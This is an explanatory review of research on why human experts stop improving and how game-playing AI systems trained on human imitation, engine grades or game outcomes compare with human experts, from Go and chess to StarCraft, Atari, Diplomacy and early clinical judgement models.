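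Chess players improved through youth, peaked in their mid-thirties and then declined. They peaked with decades left to play, which suggests that ageing eventually harms their play more than further experience improves it. If they were limited only by having too little time to learn everything, they would still be improving when they retired. Experience still matters early on. Later generations played better at younger ages, and Strittmatter and colleagues think this is because they had gained more experience by then, possibly with the help of digital training.

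A study of shogi, or Japanese chess, seems to show a much earlier decline. Yamamura and Hayashi (2024), in *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, found that professionals' winning rates fell steadily from the age of 20. But winning rates also depend on the opponents, so a player whose moves are as good as ever will lose more often if stronger young players keep arriving. The chess study is better evidence about ageing because it used an engine to measure every generation by the same standard.

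### Plateaus and asymptotes

*Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a psychology article on limits to skill, stresses that plateaus and asymptotes need different remedies, and distinguishes real limits from "spurious" ones. A classic memory experiment by Ericsson shows how convincing a spurious limit can be. Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once, which looks like a fixed property of the brain. After more than 200 hours of training, one student could repeat 79. He was a keen runner, and his progress depended on finding a better method, which was to remember groups of digits as running times.

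Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt, in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017), use such cases to explain a common pattern in individual learning. A person levels off, gets worse for a while, and then does much better than before. Performance dips while the person tries a new method they have not yet mastered. In a study of nine players of the video game Space Fortress, Destefano and Gray found that the smooth average curve did not resemble any one player's progress.

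To tell a temporary plateau from an asymptote, where performance has reached its limit, people have to change the method or the feedback and see whether performance rises. The length of the flat stretch doesn't distinguish the two. If performance doesn't rise, that shows only that this particular change did not help.

### Professionals who gain nothing from experience

In many occupations, people with decades of experience do no better than people with a few years. In Ericsson's review, financial advisers' stock advice is not reliably better than novices', and wine experts describe unlabelled wines only slightly better than regular drinkers. The review also cites research in which accuracy and consistency fell with years of experience among auditors and among general physicians interpreting heart sounds and X-rays.

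The best-known evidence on doctors is a systematic review by Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which covered 62 evaluations of how doctors' age or years in practice related to their knowledge or quality of care. In 32, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. A further 13 found no relationship. Only two found that experience helped on any measure without a later decline.

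These results don't show that individual doctors get worse. Most of the studies compared older and younger doctors at one point in time, and the two groups had gone to medical school in different decades. Many also measured whether doctors followed current guidelines, which the younger ones had learned as students. An older doctor could be as good as ever by the standards of 1975 and still score badly. Skills that guidelines don't cover, such as noticing that a patient looks seriously ill, would barely affect these scores. The review is stronger evidence that experience alone doesn't keep doctors up to date than that doctors learn nothing from experience.

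Goldberg and colleagues (2016) followed the same 170 psychotherapists over time, which avoided comparing therapists from different generations. The data covered an average of 4.7 years per therapist, and nearly 18 at most. The researchers measured how much the symptoms of 6,591 patients changed between the start and end of treatment. On average, therapists' results got very slightly worse with experience, whether measured in years or in patients seen. The decline remained after controlling for how ill the patients were and for other factors. However, patients of more experienced therapists were less likely to drop out early, and some therapists did improve.

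The researchers did not assign patients to therapists at random, so experienced therapists may have received harder cases in ways the data did not capture. A therapist who keeps more patients from dropping out could also have a lower average result, if those patients were doing badly. But the study makes it unlikely that therapists improve much just by seeing more patients.

In another study from the same year, Goldberg and colleagues looked at an agency that was trying to change this. It tracked every patient's progress, showed therapists their results, and had them discuss problems and practise handling them. Over seven years, 153 therapists treated 5,128 patients, and results improved by about 0.035 standard deviations a year. The improvement was small, and the study had no comparison agency. Still, if the feedback caused the improvement, the therapists in the other study had been on a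 plateau.

### When experience teaches

Experience does teach people in other fields. In a 1992 paper, the psychologist James Shanteau compared occupations and found that weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, among others, performed well. He found that clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers performed poorly. Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists, depending on the task. The successful experts mostly judged physical things or well-defined problems that came up repeatedly, and they got feedback on their judgements. Those who performed poorly mostly had to predict human behaviour, which is less regular, and got less feedback.

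Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, called these "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. Feedback is prompt, accurate and complete in a kind environment, and missing, late or misleading in a wicked one. His example of a wicked one is an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The doctor went from bed to bed feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

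This doctor got plenty of quick feedback on outcomes, but it misled him because his own actions were causing those outcomes. An AI trained on his records would learn that his diagnoses were excellent, and a more sample-efficient AI would learn it sooner. To discover the mistake, someone would have to avoid touching some patients' tongues and see what happened to those patients.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein brought together two opposed lines of research in a 2009 paper. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right, while Kahneman had studied experts who were confident and wrong. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

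Experts can stop improving because they lack useful clues or because they lack feedback, and the two problems set different limits. Stock pickers get clear, regular feedback, but prices contain few clues about how they will change. More data or a better learner could improve predictions only slightly, so this limit is close to an asymptote. Therapists may well have useful clues but seldom learn which ones mattered. Their limit is a plateau that better records could end.

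Doctors can get rapid feedback in some areas of medicine but not in others. In *Why skills plateau*, the health policy blogger afrakt points out that a doctor may wait a long time to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out. He says regular, rapid feedback is possible in surgery and in reading medical images. Trainees can get it in image reading by working through old scans whose diagnoses other tests have since confirmed. But in ordinary work, a radiologist may send off a report and hear nothing more about the patient.

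### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go gives the clearest test of whether an apparent limit on expert skill was only a plateau, because professional players suddenly got a new kind of feedback. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had trained partly by self-play, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Open-source programs of similar design followed in 2017, and professionals began to study with them.

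*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used such a program, KataGo, to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo gave its own move a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's move 52 per cent, the human scored 97.

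Scores were nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. These professionals had always had outcome feedback, since every game had a winner. But a professional game lasts more than 200 moves, and the loser can't tell from the result which of them were mistakes. Players and their teachers had to work that out for themselves, and they could all be wrong about the same move. The new programs scored each move separately.

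Players might simply have memorised the programs' favourite moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still showed a similar rise.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence of moves that no earlier game in the data contained. Quality nevertheless rose up to about move 50.
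- Players also chose better replies when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have stopped helping.

The tests make it unlikely that players had only memorised sequences. They seem to have learned something general about which moves are good, though a player could still have memorised a program's second choice, or a pattern that appears in many positions.

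The players also became more willing to try new moves. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, which nearly closed the gap. This may have happened because players could now test an idea at home before risking it in a tournament.

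Other studies found less change in the variety of play. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI had a modest, short-lived effect on the mix of opening moves. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, even conclude that AI made professionals' play less diverse while advancing their knowledge. These results are compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings, because players can abandon old sequences earlier and still all adopt the same new ideas.

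The long flat line is good evidence that professionals gained little during their careers, but weaker evidence that the best players of 2015 were no better than those of 1950. Shin and colleagues gave each player a separate baseline, so their yearly figures mainly track how the same people's play changed over time. The line would also have looked flat if every generation had started out stronger than the last and then stayed at that level. In chess, Strittmatter and colleagues compared generations and found that play "increased steadily over the course of the twentieth century", as quoted in Nautilus.

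### What changed when the programs arrived

The 2023 study had no control group, so the internet or better training schools could in principle have caused the rise. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study by two of the same researchers and a colleague, partly addresses this problem. It used 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. South Korean men must serve in the military before they turn 29, and players who were conscripts when the programs appeared had little chance to use them.

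The conscripts' play did not improve. After the open-source programs were released, the other players closed the gap to the program by 0.28 percentage points more per move than the conscripts did, with a standard error of 0.09. Conscripts also have less time to study and play, but military service had no significant effect on the quality of moves in 2015, before any of these programs existed. The conscripts may still have been held back partly by missing other players' discussions of the programs' ideas.

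For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could see its moves but had no program to analyse positions with. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, published 50 games that the program had played against itself. In that period, players with access to this material improved by 0.08 percentage points more than the conscripts, with a standard error of 0.13, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Clear improvement came when players could enter any position, compare the chances of winning after different moves, and see how the program would answer each one.

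So these experts gained little from the chance to copy a superhuman player's moves and much more from feedback on their own. This matches the difference between imitation and outcome feedback in machines, but the comparison is imperfect. Few games were published, while the programs supplied endless new examples as well as scores. Players may also have needed more than 19 months to learn from AlphaGo's moves.

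Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured the change in 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. Before the programs were available, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the program's best move. Afterwards this loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 31 per cent. Players at all levels improved, younger ones the most. Most of the gain came from players making fewer large errors and reducing the size of their worst error in a game.

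Style may have begun to change earlier. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This kind of complexity was stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Go programs had improved by 2008 but were still much weaker than professionals, so they are unlikely to have started the change. Complexity is not a direct measure of how well people played.

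### How far the new feedback took them

The 2023 study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. Shin and colleagues' earlier study found no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140, where players were furthest behind the program. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle of the game as fights accumulate, while the errors of a mixed group of programs seem to stay low.

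The difference probably reflects limits on what people can remember and calculate. Similar openings recur, so a lesson from one game helps in the next. By the middle of the game, nearly every position is new, and players have to work out long sequences of moves in their heads with the clock running. Better feedback at home helps less with this. However, the Korean data end in 2020, when players had had the new programs for less than two and a half years.

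The best chess players have had superhuman training partners since the mid-2000s, so chess provides evidence over a longer period. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed more than 11.6 million moves from games involving each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors from 1985 to 2021. The leading players improved gradually from the mid to late 1990s, when computers became useful to them, until the early 2010s, and then levelled off. Juniors improved abruptly around 1999. Programs like AlphaGo's successors, which arrived in the late 2010s, had no visible effect on the best players.

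Bilalić and colleagues offer a plausible reason why Go players gained so much more than chess players. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was far weaker than a professional, so players went almost at once from no useful machine feedback to superhuman feedback. Chess players had received superhuman feedback gradually, and the new engines were fewer than 30 Elo points stronger than the old ones. This fits Gaessler and Piezunka's earlier finding, in *Training with AI* (2023), that the first chess computers helped players by substituting for scarce human training partners. Those machines were too weak to help the elite. Part of the contrast with Go may come from the method, though, since Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game, and Go players gained most in the opening.

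Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, has a rating of about 2850, while the engine Stockfish is above 3550. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against it. Human players have had feedback from superhuman engines for well over a decade without coming close to matching them. The current ceiling on human chess therefore looks much more like a limit set by the human brain than the ceiling in Go did in 2015.

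### Which causes the evidence supports

Several of the possible causes of a ceiling clearly do limit experts, often in the same field. The evidence is strongest for missing or late feedback, and it comes from the Go studies by Shin and colleagues and Choi and colleagues. The therapy agency provides weaker evidence for the same cause. An AI that had learned only from human Go games in 2015 might have gained little from a thousand more careers of games beyond a more consistent version of what professionals already believed.

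Limits of memory, speed and age are another possible explanation. Strittmatter and colleagues found that players decline after their mid-thirties, and Bilalić and colleagues' results in chess and Cerioli and colleagues' error rates in Go also support this explanation. The large differences between people in Hambrick and colleagues' review suggest that ability matters too, although they don't show which abilities.

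The evidence gives less support to the idea that experts stop improving because one lifetime holds too little experience. The violinists' practice hours and the earlier success of younger chess generations show that experience matters while people are building skill. But the therapists did not improve as they saw more patients, and chess players peak long before they run out of time to play. More experience probably helps most where people already get good feedback on each attempt, which is Ericsson's other condition.

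None of these studies directly tests whether inconsistent judgement limits how good experts become. It seems to play some part, since some doctors and auditors became less consistent with experience, and Go players improved mostly by avoiding large errors. Some of those errors were presumably slips the same player would not have made on another day. Others must have been mistakes that nearly everyone made, because otherwise professionals could have found them without a machine.

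Finally, experts may stop improving because the task allows no better performance. The stockbrokers in Shanteau's comparison come closest to this. We know that human players have not reached this limit in chess and Go only because engines play better than they do. In a field where nothing outperforms the experts, those who have reached the limit look the same as those who all miss the same thing.

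## Games learned from human play and from results

Go professionals improved quickly once programs could grade their moves one by one. Researchers have changed the training signal of machines in much the same way, but in controlled experiments. They can keep the game and the network the same, train one copy on records of human play and another on results, and have the two play each other. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2022. The programs are old by AI standards, but that matters little because the experiments compare training signals, not how strong the programs were.

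### How AlphaGo Zero learned

To build AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network to predict human experts' moves, improved it through self-play, and trained another network to predict who would win. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. For any position, it gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its parameters are random at first, so it plays randomly. Training repeats five steps.

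1. Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimate of the positions that a move has led to so far. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, so likely but neglected moves get a turn. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there, and the search updates Q for the moves on the way.
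2. The search ends up trying good moves most often. The program converts the number of tries into new probabilities, π, and chooses its move from them.
3. It plays the game to the end against itself. The rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. If the new network wins more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the current best one, it takes over the self-play. Its searches now start from better guesses.

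Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50 per cent and move B 10 per cent. The search finds that A loses a group of stones six moves later, so it uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. Training then pushes the network's probability for B from 10 per cent towards 75 per cent.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, step 4 minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when p equals π, and developers use the same kind of term to train an imitator. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore learns by imitating its own play after a search, which is usually much stronger than its first guesses. Unlike a fixed set of human games, this play improves whenever the network does, and training on the winners of real games keeps the network's estimates from drifting from the truth.

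### The same network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert games from the online server KGS. On games between professionals, this network predicted both the moves and the winner better than the self-taught one did. Yet the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. The better predictor of expert play was therefore the weaker player, as one would expect if experts share some mistakes.

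Two details complicate the comparison. The human-trained network also learned a little from who won each game, though its training gave that signal only a hundredth of the usual weight. The self-taught network could make as many new games as it needed, and if it played at a steady rate, it had played about 1.6 million by the end of the first day.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and this network reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. By the Elo formula, the older version would win about one game in four thousand.

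Most of that gap may have little to do with human data. Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same self-play games and found that a newer type of layer added over 600 points and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. The older program had also learned partly from self-play. The match between two networks of the same design is therefore better evidence about the training signal than the final ratings.

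A program that starts from human games can still surpass human players. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating people and had some hand-made inputs. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games and reached a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89–11, but the two programs differed in too many ways to conclude that starting from human games caused the loss.

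During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later tended to play variations that they had not known. It learned ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, late in its training, although human beginners learn them early.

AlphaGo Zero passed the best players while learning far less efficiently than they do. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a professional can play about five games a day. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's training runs of 4.9 million and 29 million games would take a person about 2,700 years and almost 16,000 years. A program that can practise this much does not need human sample efficiency to surpass experts.

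DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess and shogi in AlphaZero. A later program, MuZero, could search without the rules because it learned from play to predict the consequences of its actions.

### StarCraft needed both signals

StarCraft II is harder to learn from results alone. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. Each step has about 10^26 possible actions, and a game involves thousands of actions before anyone wins.

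*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar. It first imitated 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22 per cent, and then trained on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. The imitator had an average rating of 3,699, which put it above 84 per cent of players but near the bottom of the group it had learned from. The chess networks that learned from weak players did better relative to their teachers. One reason may be that Vinyals and colleagues wanted the imitator to reproduce the full variety of human strategies, since it was only a starting point.

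In the second stage, AlphaStar played against a league of other agents, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The league included frozen copies of earlier versions and agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. This prevented a common failure of simple self-play, in which an agent learns to beat its latest opponent but can no longer beat earlier ones. After 44 days, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of players.

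AlphaStar played at an expert level but did not surpass the best experts. Of the roughly 90,000 players ranked on the European server, between about 60 and 220 had higher ratings, depending on which of the game's three races AlphaStar played. It improved between the 27th day of training and the last, so nothing suggests that it had reached a limit.

Vinyals and colleagues also measured what the human data contributed by removing its uses one at a time, in a simplified test with one map, one pairing of races and a fixed amount of training. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores zero.

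| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices | 1,400 |
| The same, with added rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

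Without human data, the agent could not match the easiest built-in opponent. Imitating human play alone made it far better. Starting from the imitator and then training on wins and losses added only 84 rating points. When the agent also had to stay fairly close to human play throughout, the gain over imitation alone rose to 604 points, enough to beat the imitator in about 97 games out of 100.

Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but building them and using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Clumsy attempts make the agent lose more often, so it learns to stop trying. It can learn the whole sequence from human games. Greater sample efficiency would only partly solve this problem, because an agent that never succeeds by chance has no successes to learn from.

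The test does not prove that learning StarCraft from results alone is impossible, since the training was limited. Human knowledge can also enter through the rewards. OpenAI Five beat a professional team at Dota 2, a similarly complex game, without imitating human games, but its developers wrote rewards by hand for intermediate achievements and simplified some of the rules.

Records of human games include the results as well as the moves, so a learner might surpass imitation without playing new games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested this on about 1.4 million StarCraft games, more than 30 years of play. Its best agents first learned to predict what people did and who then won, and used their predictions of the winner to choose better actions. They won 90 per cent of games against the original AlphaStar agent that only imitated people, though part of the improvement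 was due to a better network.

Most ways of using the results failed. Several methods that work on small problems could not beat plain imitation of the same games, and some never won against the weakest test opponent. This is partly because any set of recorded games contains only a tiny fraction of the possible actions. If a learner wrongly estimates that an untried action would be excellent, it cannot discover the error without playing new games to test it.

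### Learning from an engine's grades

These experiments combine reinforcement learning with a better signal than human moves provide. A chess experiment helps to separate the two. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains about 15 billion estimates. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, then had it play the move with the highest prediction.

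The network never played a game during training, and it does not search when it plays. Even so, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and the network's occasional tactical mistakes may do more damage against programs.

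A smaller experiment shows how much the form of the training signal matters. Ruoss and colleagues trained copies of a network with 9 million parameters on 40 million examples each. One copy learned which move Stockfish thought best, and others learned its grades for moves or positions. The copies that learned grades were about 250 to 260 Elo points stronger, enough to score about four points out of five against the copy that learned best moves. All the copies learned from Stockfish, but knowing only the best move doesn't show whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost at once. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a network trained to imitate moves could largely catch up if it learned Stockfish's full set of preferences among them. The extra information in grades may also explain why Go professionals learned more from them than from AlphaGo's games.

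A network can play chess at grandmaster level without any reinforcement learning of its own, but it needs a training signal that contains more about the consequences of moves than human experts know. The strength of whatever produces that signal roughly limits the strength of the network. Stockfish rated 2,713 against other programs under the conditions in which it graded the moves, about 400 points above the network trained on its grades. Ruoss and colleagues write that such training "is unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the engine that supplies the grades.

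Stockfish gets its ability from searching enormous numbers of possible continuations and evaluating the positions at the end, rather than from imitating grandmasters. Its evaluation network learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. Those rules of thumb can be rough because the search corrects many of their errors by calculating what happens next. Calculation from exact rules is therefore another way, besides reinforcement learning, to produce a signal better than human judgement. Where nobody has exact rules, more of that signal has to come from outcomes.

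### Two hours of Atari

All the programs described so far used far more experience than a person. A benchmark called Atari 100k, made up of 26 old video games, comes closest to directly testing what happens at human sample efficiency. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play, and learns from the screen and the score. The human testers it is compared with also had about two hours to get used to each game.

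The benchmark reports performance as

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A score of 100 per cent therefore means matching the testers, and zero means doing no better than pressing buttons at random. In 2021, the agent EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built on MuZero, became the first to pass the testers on average, with a mean of 194.3 per cent and a median of 109.0. The agent DQN had needed 500 times as much play to reach a mean of 220 per cent and a median of 96.

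The median is more informative than the mean because EfficientZero scored over 1,400 per cent in one game, Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Without this game, the mean would be about 145 per cent. The agent beat the testers in 14 games and lost in 12, sometimes badly. It reached only 15 per cent of the human level in Ms Pacman and almost zero in Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare. According to *EfficientZero V2* (2024), the agent's successor raised the mean to 242.8 per cent and the median to 128.6 per cent.

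MuZero scored a median of 22.7 per cent with the same two hours. EfficientZero's most important addition was training its internal model of the game to predict a compressed version of the next screen. The score is a single number that often doesn't change, while the next screen provides several hundred numbers to learn from at every step. Without this addition, EfficientZero's median fell from 109 to 34 per cent. Its efficiency came largely from learning how the game works, and it used the score to learn what to aim for.

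The testers were far from expert. Ericsson estimated that reaching an acceptable level in everyday skills takes up to 50 hours, and they had had two. The scoring rules of some games also show that they could have done much better. In Breakout, the first wall of bricks is worth 432 points; the human score was 30.5 and EfficientZero's was 414. In Boxing, a player wins by knockout at 100 points; the human lead averaged 12 points and EfficientZero's averaged 53. In Pong, a perfect result is 21–0; the human player won by about 15 points on average and EfficientZero by about 20.

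These agents therefore show that a machine can learn some games as fast as an adult and surpass that adult within the same two hours, even without the adult's lifelong familiarity with balls, walls and ladders. They don't show what would happen if both practised for ten years. The results do count against one simple version of the idea that learning as efficiently as people means having human limits, since agents trained to raise a score did not level off at the human players' level, although the human players had not levelled off either.

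### Games that depend on other people

In all these games, a good move is good against almost any opponent, but in Diplomacy a move's value depends much more on who the other players are. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, often another player's, and the support order must match the attack exactly. Researchers mostly study a version without conversation, in which players must signal their intentions through their moves.

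Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to cooperate with, it scored 87 per cent against top human players over 26 games, or 78 per cent after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player game, an average player scores one seventh, about 14.3 per cent. DORA scored 11.0 per cent when playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. Another agent from the same team, which started from human data, scored 36.3 per cent against the same six opponents.

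Weakness alone does not explain DORA's result, because in the reverse set-up a single SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored just 1.1 per cent. Each agent did badly among players with different habits. Even two separately trained versions of DORA could not work together, and one copy of either version among six of the other scored only 3 to 8 per cent.

The difference has a mathematical explanation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods approach a strategy that, in a balanced game, will not lose on average to any opponent. When players need to cooperate, many sets of conventions can work, and self-play may settle on one that people don't use. For example, an agent that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not invent English. Even unlimited computation doesn't help, because nothing in the agent's own games indicates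 which conventions people follow.

A later agent, Diplodocus, combined the two signals. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had it maximise

expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance measures how much the agent's move probabilities differ from those of an imitator of human games. With a large λ, the agent plays like a person, and with a small one it plays mainly to win. During training, Diplodocus modeled the other players as varying in how closely they followed human habits, and it then played with a small λ itself. AlphaStar used a similar penalty to help it find good strategies. In Diplomacy, the human data also helps the agent predict what its partners will do.

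Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans, who didn't know which player was the agent. One version of Diplodocus came first among the 43 participants with at least five games, with an average score of 27 per cent. DORA came 32nd with 13 per cent. The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it was almost certainly much better than DORA.

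Playing Diplomacy well thus requires facts about people, which human data provides and better feedback from self-play cannot. In principle, an agent could collect these facts by playing against people instead of reading their old games. But people play slowly, so the agent would have to learn from few games, and human sample efficiency would make a large difference here.

### Search, speed and feedback

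A program can beat people because it has learned better judgement, looks further ahead, or acts faster. Only better judgement is directly relevant to whether learning from results makes a learner surpass experts.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's superiority over people depended on search, the calculation it did during the game. When its final network played its likeliest move without searching, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tests, search added 440 to 480 rating points to the best search-free versions of AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero. But search does not explain why the self-taught Go player beat the one trained on human games, because both had the same thinking time.

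Bakhtin and colleagues' 2021 experiments separate the two gains more directly. Agents with the same type of network each played against six copies of SearchBot. An imitator scored 2.1 per cent. Adding a search that looked one turn ahead, guided by what the network had learned from human games, raised this to 13.9 per cent, roughly level with its opponents. Training on the results of self-play as well raised it to 36.3 per cent, well above them.

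Speed matters most in StarCraft, where a computer could give thousands of precise commands a minute. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to about 22 actions every five seconds and restricted its view of the map. Vinyals and colleagues found that halving the action limit lowered its rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392, possibly because the agent then worked on fast manoeuvres at the expense of strategy. These ratings come from games against other agents, so precise control may still have helped against people. But AlphaStar did not search ahead, and its rise from the top 16 per cent of players to the top 0.2 per cent is probably the best evidence from these games of what training on results can add to imitation.

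Speed may explain more of the Atari results. The benchmark allows an agent about 14 decisions a second, and several of EfficientZero's biggest wins, including Breakout and Boxing, were in games that reward quick, accurate reactions. Its failures in slower games such as Private Eye fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that two hours of play produced too few points to learn from.

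## Diagnosis and forecasting learned from expert opinion and from outcomes

The result of a game is known as soon as it ends, but finding out whether a patient had heart disease or whether a government fell can take a second test or a year of waiting. Asking an expert is usually quicker and cheaper. Developers of medical and forecasting systems therefore often have a choice of labels (the answers that a system learns to predict). They can use what experts said or what turned out to be true. Psychologists began comparing the two long before neural networks could analyze medical scans.

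### Copying a clinician with a formula

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics in the United States. Each patient had answered a long personality questionnaire that gave 11 scores. Clinicians had diagnosed roughly half the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists then used only the scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

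For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings and did not use the diagnoses, so each formula only imitated one psychologist.

Goldberg measured accuracy as a correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they copied, and none was much worse.

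Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, so a psychologist who sees the same scores twice may rate them differently. The formula keeps the psychologist's usual weights and drops the scatter. An equation shows how much this is worth:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Here r is the psychologist's accuracy. R_e is the accuracy of the best formula of this type, fitted to the true diagnoses. R_s is how closely the psychologist's own formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings. G is how well that formula agrees with the best one. C measures any real skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as spotting a telling combination of scores.

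The formula that copies the psychologist has an accuracy of G × R_e. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term of the equation is therefore 0.24 and the second about 0.05, which gives the psychologist an accuracy of 0.29. (Goldberg's own average is 0.28, because averaging the pieces separately gives a slightly different answer.) The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Compared with the psychologist, the formula gains 0.07 from perfect consistency and loses 0.05 because it misses whatever the psychologist noticed that a weighted sum leaves out.

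A formula fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses scored 0.46. Goldberg fitted and scored it on the same patients, which inflates its score, but the usual correction lowers it only to about 0.45 because the formula had 11 weights and there were 861 patients. The best of the 29 psychologists scored 0.39.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to these averages scored 0.33, so copying the group brought no further gain, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the scatter. Averaging barely improved the weights, though, raising G only from 0.68 to 0.72. This means that the psychologists mostly misjudged the same scores in the same direction, and, as with the chess imitators, a vote among experts can't correct errors they share.

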